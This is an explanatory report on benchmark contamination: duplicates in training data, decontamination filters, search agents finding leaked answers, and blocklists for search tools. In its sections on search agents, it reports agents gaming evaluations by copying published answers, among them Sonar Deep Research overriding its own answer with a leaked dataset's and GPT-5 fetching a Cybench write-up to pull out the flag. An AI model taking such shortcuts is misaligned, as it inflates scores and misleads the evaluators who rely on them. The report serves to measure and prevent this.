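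On MBPP, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, which looks like memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. That result is hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles.

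Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether the rise on unseen questions could reflect better reasoning in general, using a related benchmark for each of the three. Training on MuSR duplicates made no difference on TrueDetective, another set of mystery stories, and they call a gain that stays within one benchmark "shallow generalization". They acknowledge that this evidence is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective throughout and a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. Some of the 22 points also came from the quality of the worked solutions. In a shorter run on exact copies, accuracy reached 87.1% with solutions by Opus 4.5 and 82.5% with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

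They then tested a level of contamination closer to what might occur by accident. In their search, 40% of the sampled MBPP matches were duplicates, which implies about four duplicates of each test question in every 10,000 training examples. They therefore put four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries into a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples and trained three base models on it for ten passes. On the other 125 mysteries, these models beat versions trained on clean data by 11.4 points (Olmo 3 7B), 9.9 points (Qwen3 8B) and 11.4 points (Qwen3.5 9B).

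The duplication rate is realistic for a single MBPP question, but less clearly so for a benchmark like MuSR, because it comes from common programming exercises and the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Together, the duplicates made up 5% of the training examples. Olmo 3 showed no gap on unseen questions after five passes, and the gap appeared later partly because the clean version got worse. The experiment is good evidence that duplicates can raise scores on questions that weren't leaked, but it doesn't justify subtracting 10 or 11 points from a published score.

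### Shortlist, judge, remove

Some developers now filter by meaning as well as by text. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes an 8-gram filter followed by an embedding search. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks for agents with 3,251 test items, by exact text, near-duplicate text and meaning. The chip company NVIDIA gives a more detailed account in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), its October report on two open models. Its filter has four steps:

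1. **Normalise.** The program reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips any template text that recurs across the dataset.
2. **Shortlist.** It compares the sample with every benchmark question in two ways. Verbatim overlap is the share of the question's n-grams (n = 8 and 13) that occur in the sample. For semantic overlap, the program cuts both texts into overlapping windows of 512 bytes and takes the highest cosine similarity between any two windows. For each question it keeps the 20 samples with the best combined score, plus the top two on each measure. A pair goes forward only if its verbatim overlap is at least 0.5 or its semantic overlap at least 0.75.
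3. **Judge.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads each pair and chooses a label. Four labels count as contamination: direct copy, paraphrase, answer leakage (solving the training problem yields the benchmark's answer) and method leakage (the same method solves both, and only surface details or numbers differ). A shared topic or style is benign. The judge also rates the unfair advantage from 0 to 4.
4. **Remove.** The program deletes a sample if any of its pairs has a contaminating label and a rating of 3 or 4.

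The windows let the program find a question inside a longer text, and the shortlist makes it practical to use a strong model as the judge.

NVIDIA filtered its post-training data against 30 benchmarks and separately probed the trained model with a method called CoDeC. The filter removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data. These samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. They matched a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and about a tenth of MMLU-Pro.

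Several of the removed samples were MATH-500 problems in Chinese. Some of these asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator instead of the fraction itself. They shared almost no n-grams with the benchmark. Other removed samples contained an HLE question as one step in a longer problem.

### Recall on planted copies

Nobody has a complete list of the real leaks in a training set, so NVIDIA measured recall, the share of leaks that a filter catches, on leaks it planted. It altered every question in GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1 in 13 ways and at four strengths, producing about 14,000 variants. It mixed these with 12,763 questions from other benchmarks in the same fields. A model other than the judge wrote the paraphrases and translations, so the judge couldn't recognise its own style.

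The judge caught 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench tasks and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions, with one false positive. On Terminal-Bench, verbatim overlap alone caught 26.3% and embeddings alone 61.2%. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* also gives the recall of all three signals together for each type of change:

| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (verbatim copy) | 100% | 100% |
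| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Cropped to the beginning | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Abstraction (a more general version of the problem) | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Random words removed | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Recall could be lower on real leaks than on the planted variants. Every planted variant started from the test question, whereas people or models produced many real duplicates independently of it. The most common type of duplicate that Spiesberger and colleagues found was a different problem with the same algorithm, and none of the 13 changes closely matches it. The closest is abstraction, which had the lowest recall of the three changes that a language model made.

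Real duplicates also compete with more samples for places on the shortlist than the planted variants did in the test. The test pool held a limited number of other questions, while the real post-training data has about 23 million samples. The filter keeps any sample that doesn't reach the shortlist, so if a question has 50 duplicates, some may survive only because others filled the places.

The figures may also be too low, because the strongest changes damaged some questions so badly that the result no longer identified the original, and NVIDIA still counted these as misses. The overall recall averages over a mix of changes that NVIDIA chose, so the figures for each type of change are more useful. To estimate recall on real leaks, a developer could have people read a random sample of the pairs that the filter kept, including some from just below the shortlist.

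The false positive rate has a similar weakness. The clean questions used to measure it came from other benchmarks. For the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, for example, the clean questions were code repairs from SWE-bench Pro. Ordinary training problems may be more like the test questions, which would make them harder to tell apart from leaks.

### The same filter on a pretraining corpus

NVIDIA describes using the filter only on post-training data. Pretraining text is far larger, and embedding it takes a lot of computing. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 processors, or some 380 processor-hours, to embed their 260 GB of text. Nearly all of that text was the 1% sample of pretraining data, so the whole corpus would take roughly 100 times as long, or about 38,000 processor-hours. NVIDIA's embedding model is less than a tenth the size of theirs and would cut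 this several-fold. Most outside auditors, unlike large developers, can't afford that much computing.

The judge's workload depends on the number of benchmark questions and the length of the shortlist, so it doesn't have to grow with the corpus. NVIDIA's judge flagged around 3% of its pairs as severe contamination, which implies it checked roughly 700,000 pairs. But if the shortlist stays the same length as the corpus grows, recall will probably fall because there are more candidates for each place.

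*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a trillion-token pretraining corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, which its makers released without decontamination. If a source page contains a test question, an English n-gram filter is unlikely to find its translations. Filtering the English sources before translation takes much less work than filtering every translation, and the makers filtered the sources first for their own training experiment.

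A broad definition of a duplicate could also require a developer to delete a lot of useful data. If four in every 10,000 examples duplicate each MBPP question, removing the duplicates of all 257 test questions would delete up to 10% of the data. The real figure would be lower because one example can duplicate several questions, but most of the deleted text would still be ordinary programming lessons, which a developer might reasonably refuse to remove.

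### Where a leak ends and legitimate practice begins

The reworded duck question is the easiest case to call contamination, because it gives away the answer to a test question and the model can score without working anything out. The effect on the score is the same even though whoever wrote the training text may never have seen the benchmark. Rewordings are harder to classify when the question is factual. Yang and colleagues count a training example about the meat in a Reuben sandwich as a rephrased MMLU question, but a cookbook would teach the same fact, and MMLU is supposed to test whether a model knows such things. For factual questions, it makes sense to count a copy of the question as contamination, but not every page that states the answer.

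A test question that reuses a training question's template with new numbers is harder to classify. A GSM8K test problem gives Emil's age, relates it to his father's and brother's, and asks for the sum of those two ages. A problem in the training split has the same structure, with Diane, Alex and Allison. The answers are 50 and 47, so memorising one doesn't give the other. Yang and colleagues suspected that models trained on such cases memorise the solution pattern, but they left open whether this is contamination.

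Look-alike questions arguably count as contamination because practice on them changes what the test measures. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three GSM8K-style problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists this kind of practice as a separate type of contamination, and cites evidence that high-scoring models often fail when someone changes a problem's names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

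However, GSM8K's makers published the training split for models to learn from. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) says that training on other data from the same domain is not contamination. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) accepts that minor variants of a task might count as contamination, but notes that prior exposure also strongly affects people's results on cognitive tests.

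An evaluator can often avoid this argument by comparing the model's scores on the original questions and on altered versions. *Benchmark Contamination* recommends choosing harmless changes, such as new names and numbers, before the test and reporting both scores. If they are about the same, the model hasn't merely memorised particular questions. Similar scores don't rule out heavy practice on the template, which would raise both.

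The argument for counting a shared method as contamination is that the method can be all a model needs. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) has the broadest definition, which counts any semantically close information that is enough to point towards the right answer. Taken literally, this covers most textbooks. A student who learns the standard algorithm for the largest sum, and then recognises that a question about 0s and 1s is the same problem in another form, has done what a programming test is meant to reward. *Gym-Anything* (2026), which separates training tasks from test tasks for software agents, uses a narrower rule. Two tasks must stay on the same side of the split if they are nearly interchangeable, but tasks on opposite sides may share individual steps.

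Spiesberger and colleagues report some evidence on this point that partly counts against their own definition. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised Olmo 3's HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. This isn't a direct test of shared algorithms, because the duplicates were new versions of the MBPP tasks. But a gain on a different benchmark looks more like learning to program than knowing the answers.

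There is little reason to count a shared topic as contamination. In the same experiments, texts similar in meaning to the benchmark questions but not duplicates gave almost no gain on MuSR or MBPP, and lowered the score on ZebraLogic. NVIDIA's judge also treats a shared topic as benign. Counting it would classify almost any competent model as contaminated, since a model has to read about chemistry to learn it.

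Where to draw the line between these cases depends on what the score is meant to show. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that developers may now want to train on every common kind of task, so that users rarely ask for anything unfamiliar. Training on 10,000 practice problems is good preparation if a user needs the model to solve school mathematics problems, but it is a serious confounder in a test of whether the model can reason about problems unlike any it has seen. A developer can reasonably remove rewordings and translations in either case. For templates and methods, it is more informative to leave the data in, disclose this, and report a second benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance.

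## How agents with web search come across published answers

An agent with web search works in a loop. It reasons about the question, sends a query to a search engine, receives a list of addresses with short extracts, and opens some of the pages. Then it searches again or answers. It can come across a leaked answer in an extract or on a page it opens.

An agent can find a published answer without looking for one. Suppose a benchmark asks about an obscure enzyme in unusual wording, and the agent puts some of that wording into its search query. Before the benchmark's release, the closest matches are papers about the enzyme, but afterwards the closest match may be a copy of the question with its answer.

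Han and colleagues reproduce a case in which Perplexity's agent Sonar Deep Research had already worked out an answer to an HLE question when it found a copy of HLE that a user had uploaded to Hugging Face. The agent compared its own incorrect answer with the correct one in the dataset and submitted the dataset's answer.

Other agents search for the benchmark itself. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search transcripts of agent tests for shortcuts. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent took the reference answer from Hugging Face or a paper on the preprint site arXiv.

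An agent that can run commands can download published answers without a search tool. In late 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed its logs of tests on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions in which the agent has to find a secret string. OpenAI's GPT-5 used a standard download command to fetch a write-up of one challenge, searched the text for the string's usual format, and submitted what it found. NIST identified three such solutions by GPT-5 and one by the older o3. On SWE-bench Verified, where the agents had internet access so that they could install software, o3 twice read a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair.

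### The pages that carry answers

Many of the examples below come from the list of address patterns that Wang and colleagues used to spot suspicious search results.

| Kind of page | Examples | How the answers get there |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset hosts | Hugging Face | Benchmark makers publish their files, and users upload copies |
| Papers and appendices | A paper that printed questions from the medical benchmark MedXpertQA | Researchers quote test items as examples |
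| Code repositories | GitHub | Evaluation code comes with test files, and later versions of a project contain the fix |
| Homework and document-sharing sites | Chegg, Course Hero, Quizlet, Scribd | Students and tutors post exam questions with solutions |
| Exam-preparation sites | MedicoApps, MedBullets | Publishers offer practice questions, some of which benchmark makers later collect |
| Blogs, forums and social media | Competition write-ups, Facebook pages | People explain how they solved a problem |

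The number of such pages grows as researchers use a benchmark. They convert the files to their own formats and upload them again, print sample questions in appendices, and release test logs. These are ordinary good practices, but each can add a searchable copy. Han and colleagues blacked out the answers in their illustrations to avoid adding more copies.

Benchmark makers have little control over where their answers are published. HLE and GPQA are gated on Hugging Face, so users have to obtain access before they can see the files, but anyone with access can upload an open copy. Han and colleagues found several open copies, some of which no longer had the canary string that the original files contain. They asked for some of the HLE copies to be removed or gated, which protects the benchmark but prevents anyone from repeating their experiment exactly.

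### Copies on Hugging Face in mid-2025

Han and colleagues tested three Perplexity agents, Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research, in May and June 2025. They chose Perplexity because its interface let them block sites, restrict a search to chosen sites, and filter pages by date. They ran the agents on HLE, on all 448 GPQA questions four times each, and on SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions.

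A short program checked every address that the agents retrieved. It marked a question as contaminated if an address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name, such as "gpqa" or "simple-qa". This gave the following shares:

| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

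The paper's summary figure of about 3% therefore fits HLE better than SimpleQA. The check is also crude, because it doesn't show that the page displayed the answer, and it misses any copy whose name doesn't include the benchmark's. The string "hle" also occurs in "athlete", so an unrelated sports dataset would count as a leak. The published program is case-sensitive, so it would miss a copy labelled "HLE" unless the addresses were already in lower case.

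On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was over 10 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was over 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly, but they did nearly as well on the others. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on the contaminated questions.

In the repeat run with Hugging Face blocked, accuracy on the contaminated questions fell by about 15%. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the agent and the questions stayed the same and only the available sources changed. The drop therefore can't be explained by the contaminated questions being easier or harder than the rest. The repeat run also revealed a benefit to Sonar Deep Research on GPQA that the first comparison had hidden.

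Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face address. The researchers suspected that those companies' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, the low rate was incidental and could change with a software update.

### Leaks from the rest of the web

Blocking Hugging Face lowered the score on the full benchmark only slightly, so most of the benefit of searching remained. Sonar Deep Research's HLE score was roughly three times as high with unrestricted search as with no search. Han and colleagues infer that other sources, such as blogs, papers and mirrors of the dataset, hold a large share of the useful evidence and possibly more leaks. But much of that evidence is probably legitimate background reading, and blocking one site isn't enough to determine how much of the rest is leaked answers.

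They therefore tried a date filter, which limited the agents to pages published before the benchmark's release, because a page that predates a benchmark cannot be a copy of it. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were consistently lower than with unrestricted search, but still far above the scores without search. The drop was most visible for Sonar Deep Research on HLE. GPQA scores barely changed under any of the restrictions, which suggests that the agents could answer most of those questions without the web.

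The drop on HLE and SimpleQA is good evidence that newer pages helped, but not all of that help came from leaks. The date filter also removes fair sources, such as a chemistry paper published the month after HLE's release. It relies on the dates in Perplexity's index, so it could have missed a copy of the benchmark with no date. The effect of leaks outside Hugging Face could therefore be larger or smaller than the drop.

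### When half a point matters

By the earlier estimate, copies on Hugging Face added about half a point to the agents' HLE scores. Even if every contaminated HLE question had gone from wrong to right, the gain would have been at most 3.4 points. A 15-point drop on SimpleQA's contaminated questions would lower the overall SimpleQA score by less than 0.2 points.

The leak rate that Han and colleagues measured is too low to explain the large improvements that developers report when they give a model web access. xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% on HLE without tools and 38.6% with them. Leaks at that rate could account for at most about a quarter of this gain, and probably much less.

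A difference of half a point can still change a ranking. In August 2025, the top two publicly available models on HLE without tools were Grok 4 at 25.4% and GPT-5 at 25.3%. When scores are this close, a leak that reaches only one company's search tool can determine which model ranks first.

Chance variation is larger than this. A score of 25% on 2,500 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a half-point lead means little in any case. But a leak raises the score every time, while chance is as likely to lower it as to raise it, and an evaluator can reduce some of the chance variation by repeating the test.

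### Three degrees of leak in medical tests

Wang and colleagues looked beyond Hugging Face. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose every search and page visit they could inspect, on 6,803 questions from six medical and scientific benchmarks. They distinguished three types of contamination, from mildest to most severe:

1. *Benchmark metadata leakage.* A search returns an address that suggests a benchmark or an exam site. The researchers detected this by matching addresses against a list of patterns.
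2. *Question-context leakage.* The agent retrieves the question's wording or its source passage, but not the answer. They measured the longest run of text that the page shared with the question, as a fraction of the question's length.
3. *Explicit answer leakage.* The agent retrieves the question together with its answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the retrieved text and flagged it only if it contained long verbatim passages of the question and paired them with the correct answer.

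The address patterns are broad enough to include all of GitHub and any address containing "test", "quiz" or "question", so a hospital page with "blood-test" in its address would count. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, 74% of the questions had at least one matching address in their search results.

The answer detector is much more precise. Human reviewers confirmed about 95% of the leaks it flagged on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Its recall was 83% on part of Medbullets, a smaller set of practice questions, but that estimate is based on no more than a dozen real leaks.

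The table gives the results by benchmark. The last two columns estimate inflation by subtracting the agent's accuracy on supposedly clean questions from its overall score, but they differ in which questions count as clean. The final column is calculated from Wang and colleagues' counts.

| Benchmark | Share of questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy on those | Full score | Inflation if clean means no suspicious address | Inflation if clean means no leaked answer |
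|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2.7% | 97% | 91.3% | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 7.7% | 98% | 94.9% | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 95% | 87.3% | −2.9 | +2.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 74% | 40.6% | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| HLE (149 biology and chemistry questions) | 2.0% | 100% | 24.8% | +4.1 | +1.5 |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 89% | 76.2% | +1.8 | +0.4 |

The method behind the paper's headline figure of 4%, in the fifth column, gives negative inflation on MedQA and MedMCQA, more likely because the groups of questions differ in difficulty than because leaks made the agent worse. The agent probably searches longer on hard questions, and each extra search is another chance to hit a suspicious address. The HLE figure is well within chance variation, because it is based on only 16 correct answers in the clean group.

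MedMCQA is a better example of serious inflation, although the headline method doesn't detect it. The agent found published answers to almost a quarter of the questions. Comparing these questions with the rest suggests that the score was inflated by 2.4 points. If the agent would otherwise have scored 72.5% on them, as it did on the whole set without search, the inflation was about 5.4 points.

Wang and colleagues say older benchmarks have higher leak rates because websites have had more time to copy and index them. Age is only part of the explanation, because MedQA is the oldest of the six benchmarks and has one of the lower rates. MedMCQA's questions come from exams that thousands of students prepare for, so exam sites would publish them even if AI researchers had never built a benchmark.

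In the MedQA transcripts, the agent's current answer was correct in 8% of cases at the step where it retrieved a leaked answer, and in 90% at the next step. These figures overstate the change because Wang and colleagues counted a step as incorrect if the agent hadn't yet proposed an answer. The leak sometimes misled the agent at first because the website listed the multiple-choice options in a different order. The agent usually corrected itself a step or two later.

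Retrieving only the question or its context gave no consistent benefit, but agents that did so often found the answer later. On most of the benchmarks, an agent that had found the question's wording was several times as likely to go on to find the answer as one that had not.

### Three commercial agents on the same questions

Wang and colleagues also gave the first 100 MedQA questions to three commercial agents. The agents show only the pages they visited, so the researchers searched those pages for each question and checked the matches by hand.

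| Agent | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60% | 97% | 99% |
| Step Deep Research | 9% | 92% | 93% |
| Valyu Deep Research | 0% | Not available | 87% |

Gemini opened a page with the answer for 60 of the 100 questions, but searching raised its score by only two points because it could already answer nearly all of them without search. A leak rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how much leaks inflate a score. On HLE, where a model without search might answer a quarter of the questions, the same 60% rate could more than double the score.

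Valyu's result depends on what it searches. Valyu relies on curated collections such as PubMed, the index of medical research, which don't include homework sites. When Wang and colleagues gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed abstracts, it retrieved leaked answers to most of them (the paper gives both 65% and 78%). Restricting an agent to reputable sources protects a benchmark only if the benchmark wasn't built from those sources.

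### Why the two estimates differ

The two studies' estimates of how often answers leak are closer than their headlines suggest. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE for about 3.4% of its questions, and Wang and colleagues found explicit answers for 2% of their much smaller sample. Both papers describe agents that dropped their own reasoning after finding a published answer, and both include cases in which a suspicious address brought no visible benefit.

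Han and colleagues measured half a point of inflation and Wang and colleagues measured four, mostly because they used different methods of comparison. Han and colleagues repeated the same questions, which is more reliable than comparing different groups, as Wang and colleagues did. But Han and colleagues blocked only one site, so half a point is probably too low for all leaks combined.

The two papers also count different pages. Han and colleagues count a page as a leak only if it derives from the benchmark. This excludes an exam site that published a question years before MedMCQA's makers collected it, and a filter on publication dates would not block that site either. Wang and colleagues count any page that contains the question and the answer, even if it predates the benchmark. Their rule is more useful for finding out whether the agent reasoned or copied.

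Neither rate applies directly to agents from late 2026. Han and colleagues tested models from early 2025. NIST found that GPT-5 located published solutions to Cybench more often than o3 did, so it is safer to assume that more capable agents will find more of the published answers.

### SealQA before and after its release

Another way to look for leaks is to compare scores from before and after a benchmark became public. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison for a benchmark of factual questions on which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. The researchers revised each of the 111 questions in its hardest part, SEAL-0, until several models, including GPT-4.1 with browsing, failed it on every attempt.

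Before the release, the best model in the main comparison was o3, which scored between 11.7% and 17.1% depending on how much reasoning it did. After the release, GPT-5 scored 43.2% with search and 15.3% without, and the smaller GPT-5 mini scored 41.4% with search and 6.3% without.

The timing fits a leak, but these models were also newer and may just have been better at searching. They could also draw on more reporting about events in 2025, which are the subject of about a fifth of the questions in the full SealQA set. Pham and colleagues included GPT-5 mainly as a reference point for current performance. They note that contamination is possible and that they could not stop agents from opening the dataset's links.

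Memorised answers are unlikely to explain GPT-5 mini's lead over o3, because both models' training data ends in May 2024, a year before SealQA appeared. That leaves better searching, new pages and leaks as possible explanations. Grok 4, which xAI launched after SealQA's release, scored only 20.7% with its own search tool, so the dataset's public availability alone did not produce a high score. To separate the remaining explanations, an evaluator would have to run one model with one search tool before and after the release, then repeat the later test with the dataset's pages blocked.

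### Whether finding the answer is the skill

One objection to blocking published answers is that search agents are meant to find answers online. Someone who asks one about a drug interaction wants the right answer and doesn't mind if it came from a web page. On this view, an agent that finds a published solution has done its job, and blocking the page makes the test less realistic.

The objection is strong for BrowseComp, which was built to test searching. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that BrowseComp's question writers confirmed that existing models, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, could not solve their questions. An agent that pieces the answer together from old newspaper articles and a football club's website has shown the ability the benchmark measures.

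Even there, the objection doesn't apply to a page that reproduces the BrowseComp question with its answer. An agent that finds such a page skips the search the question was designed to require. Anthropic treats these finds as unintended solutions, and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's published BrowseComp score after discovering more of them.

The objection is much weaker for HLE, which Phan and colleagues designed to resist simple lookup. A researcher with a new problem in organic chemistry will not find a page with its solution, so she can't predict how an agent would do on her problem from its success at copying HLE answers. Looking up a reaction mechanism while working out an answer is different, because she could also do that for her own problem.

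NIST's reviewers similarly ask whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it was doing anything wrong. An agent can copy an answer in good faith and still make the score invalid. In the SWE-bench cases, o3 read a fix that another programmer had already written. That shortcut would not be available in the work the benchmark is supposed to represent, because a programmer facing a new bug has no existing fix to read.

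Some benchmarks fall between these cases. SimpleQA uses factual questions to test what a model knows without help. With search switched on, reading an encyclopedia article is a reasonable way to answer, but the score no longer measures only what the model knows. Han and colleagues argue that HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA are all poor tests of search agents because none of them scores the searching itself. They recommend benchmarks designed for information seeking, which would make scores easier to interpret. An HLE score with tools can still be informative, however, if the evaluator excludes copied answers.

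Evaluators can also test search without using the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026) gives every agent the same fixed collection of human-checked documents. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a basic keyword search and 70.1% with a stronger search model, so changing the search tool alone added 14 points. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* tests agents on 232 BrowseComp questions answerable from English Wikipedia and lets them search only Wikipedia. A fixed collection keeps out new copies of the questions, but it doesn't remove answers that a model memorised in training. It also gives less evidence of how an agent would handle outdated and contradictory pages on the open web.

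## Writing and enforcing a blocklist for search tools

Enforcing a blocklist for search tools takes almost no computing, because it means checking a page's address rather than reading the page. But the list protects only against copies that somebody has already found, and only while they stay at the same address.

In June 2026, Anthropic published its full blocklist for HLE, along with the rule for applying it, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Readers can therefore check by hand whether the list would have blocked a given page.

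### The matching rule, worked by hand

Each entry on the list is a pattern, which may be a full address, the name of a site, or just a fragment. The tool compares an address with the patterns in three steps:

1. It removes every forward slash from the address and from the patterns.
2. It converts both to lower case.
3. It blocks the address if any pattern occurs anywhere inside it.

The first address below is real and the other three are invented.

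| Address | After steps 1 and 2 | Pattern inside it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `arxiv.org/abs/2501.14249` (the HLE paper) | `arxiv.orgabs2501.14249` | `2501.14249` | Blocked correctly |
| `university.example/reading/hle-paper.pdf` (the same paper) | `university.examplereadinghle-paper.pdf` | None | Missed |
| `clinichf.com/diet` (a heart-failure clinic) | `clinichf.comdiet` | `hf.co` | Blocked by mistake |
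| `blog.example/my-last-exam` (a student's diary) | `blog.examplemy-last-exam` | `last-exam` | Blocked by mistake |

The pattern `2501.14249` is the HLE paper's number on the preprint site arXiv. It matches the abstract, the PDF, every revised version, and any page on another site whose address includes the number. It can't match a copy saved under a different name.

The third row is a side effect of matching fragments. `hf.co` is a short address for Hugging Face, but the pattern also matches any site whose name ends in "hf.com", because the rule ignores where a site's name begins or ends. Anthropic avoided the same problem with Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind HLE. The pattern `scale.com` would also have blocked `grayscale.com`, so the list uses `://scale.com`, which requires the name to come straight after the `://` in an address, and `.scale.com`, which requires a dot before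 the name.

Patterns for single pages are precise, but they miss copies of the same content at other addresses. Two entries on the list each block one post on the social network X. If another user reposts the same text, the new post has its own number in its address, so neither pattern matches it. GitHub serves the same project at one address for people and another for programs, so the list has two entries for a project called DEER.

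### What the 43 patterns covered

The June list has 43 patterns, which fall into three groups by how much each one blocks:

| What the pattern names | Patterns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A whole site | 13 | Hugging Face, the homework sites Course Hero and Studocu, HLE's own website |
| A name or number on any site | 8 | `last-exam`, `hle-exam`, the arXiv numbers of five papers |
| One page, project or author profile | 22 | A document on Scribd, a discussion on Hacker News, an article in *Nature* |

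The middle group comes closest to blocking by subject, because its patterns can catch pages that nobody had found when the list was written. Anthropic extended this approach in July 2026 with the list in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which has 54 patterns and the same matching rule. The June pattern `mveteanu/HLE_PDF` named a user account and a project. Anthropic shortened it to `HLE_PDF` in July, so it also matches copies under other accounts if they keep the name. Anthropic also added a string of 40 letters and digits in the format that the version-control program Git uses to identify a saved version of a project. Such a string can match the same version on any site that includes the string in the page's address.

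### The longer list of September 2026

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, has 73 patterns for HLE. Compared with the June list, 23 are unchanged and 48 are new. The remaining two are broader versions of three June patterns. The new patterns are of several kinds:

| Kind | New patterns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent mirrors of Hugging Face | 6 | `hf.global-rail.com`, `hf.qhduan.com` |
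| Web archives | 7 | `archive.today` and six other addresses of the same service |
| Code search and project listings | 4 | `grep.app`, `sourcegraph.com` |
| Relay, translation and library-access services | 3 | `r.jina.ai`, `translate.goog`, `idm.oclc.org` |
| Project websites hosted by GitHub | 12 | `centerforaisafety.github.io/hle` |
| ModelScope, a Chinese host of models and datasets, and the manual for its testing tool | 3 | `modelscope.cn` |
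| Other sites and pages | 13 | AI reference sites, a Substack feed, a section of the shopping site AliExpress |

The relay and translation services only deliver pages from other sites, but they do so under new addresses, which a list of original addresses would not match. Archives raise the same problem because they keep copies of pages at their own addresses. About a quarter of the 48 new patterns block such routes to pages, or a third (16) if mirrors also count as routes. Most of the others name particular places where someone discussed or copied HLE.

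The September list also lacks 17 of the June patterns. These include `last-exam`, `hle-exam`, the arXiv numbers of all five papers (one of them HLE's own) and six patterns for GitHub projects (one of them HLE's official project). Anthropic published no matching rule with the September list. If the June rule still applied, the model could open the HLE paper on arXiv and HLE's official GitHub project.

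A change in the matching rule would explain much of this. All 73 patterns begin with a site's name. Eight of the missing ones named no site, and two more relied on the part of an address after a question mark. The two careful patterns for Scale AI have become plain `scale.com`, which is safe only if the tool can detect where a site's name begins. Four of the new GitHub websites have the same owner and project name as a missing GitHub pattern, so there may be a separate list of blocked projects. These are guesses based on the form of the entries, and readers of the card can't confirm them, so nobody outside the company can repeat the hand calculation above with the September list.

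### What the growth implies about earlier scores

Some of the pages added after June were already online when Anthropic tested Mythos 5. An arXiv number starts with the year and month, and one that Anthropic added in July starts with 2604, for April 2026. ModelScope and the web archives are years older. The June list was therefore incomplete on the day it came out, and it supports only the claim that Mythos 5 reached no source on that list when it scored 64.5% on HLE with tools.

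The score was not necessarily inflated. Anthropic describes the listed pages as sources known to discuss HLE, and a page can discuss a benchmark without giving any answers. The search tool may never have returned the new pages during the June test, or the model may have opened one without changing its answer. Anthropic also had another model review every transcript, which could have caught some answers copied from unlisted pages.

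Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a newer model, reports that Fable 5.1 later scored 65.6% with tools, 1.1 points above Mythos 5's score under the shorter list. Because the models differ, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the list either.

An evaluator who kept the old transcripts can check more directly by matching every address in them against the new patterns and counting the questions on which the model saw a newly listed page. If there are 30 such questions out of 2,500, those pages could have raised the score by at most 1.2 percentage points. Rerunning the 30 questions with the longer list, several times each to reduce chance variation, would give a closer estimate. Neither step accounts for copies that are still unlisted.

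### Search results, extracts and fetched pages

Search and fetch are usually separate tools. If an evaluator applies the blocklist only to the fetch tool, search results can still show extracts from blocked pages, and those extracts may contain answers. Anthropic applied the HLE blocklist to both tools.

A search result's address alone can reveal the benchmark's name, which Wang and colleagues count as the mildest type of contamination. The model might then search for the benchmark by name. Removing blocked results before they reach the model prevents this, if the tool removes the title and extract as well as the link.

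Some search tools return a summary of several web pages. Deleting a blocked address from the list of sources doesn't remove information from that page that is already in the summary. The search service has to exclude blocked pages before it writes the summary, or the evaluator has to turn summaries off.

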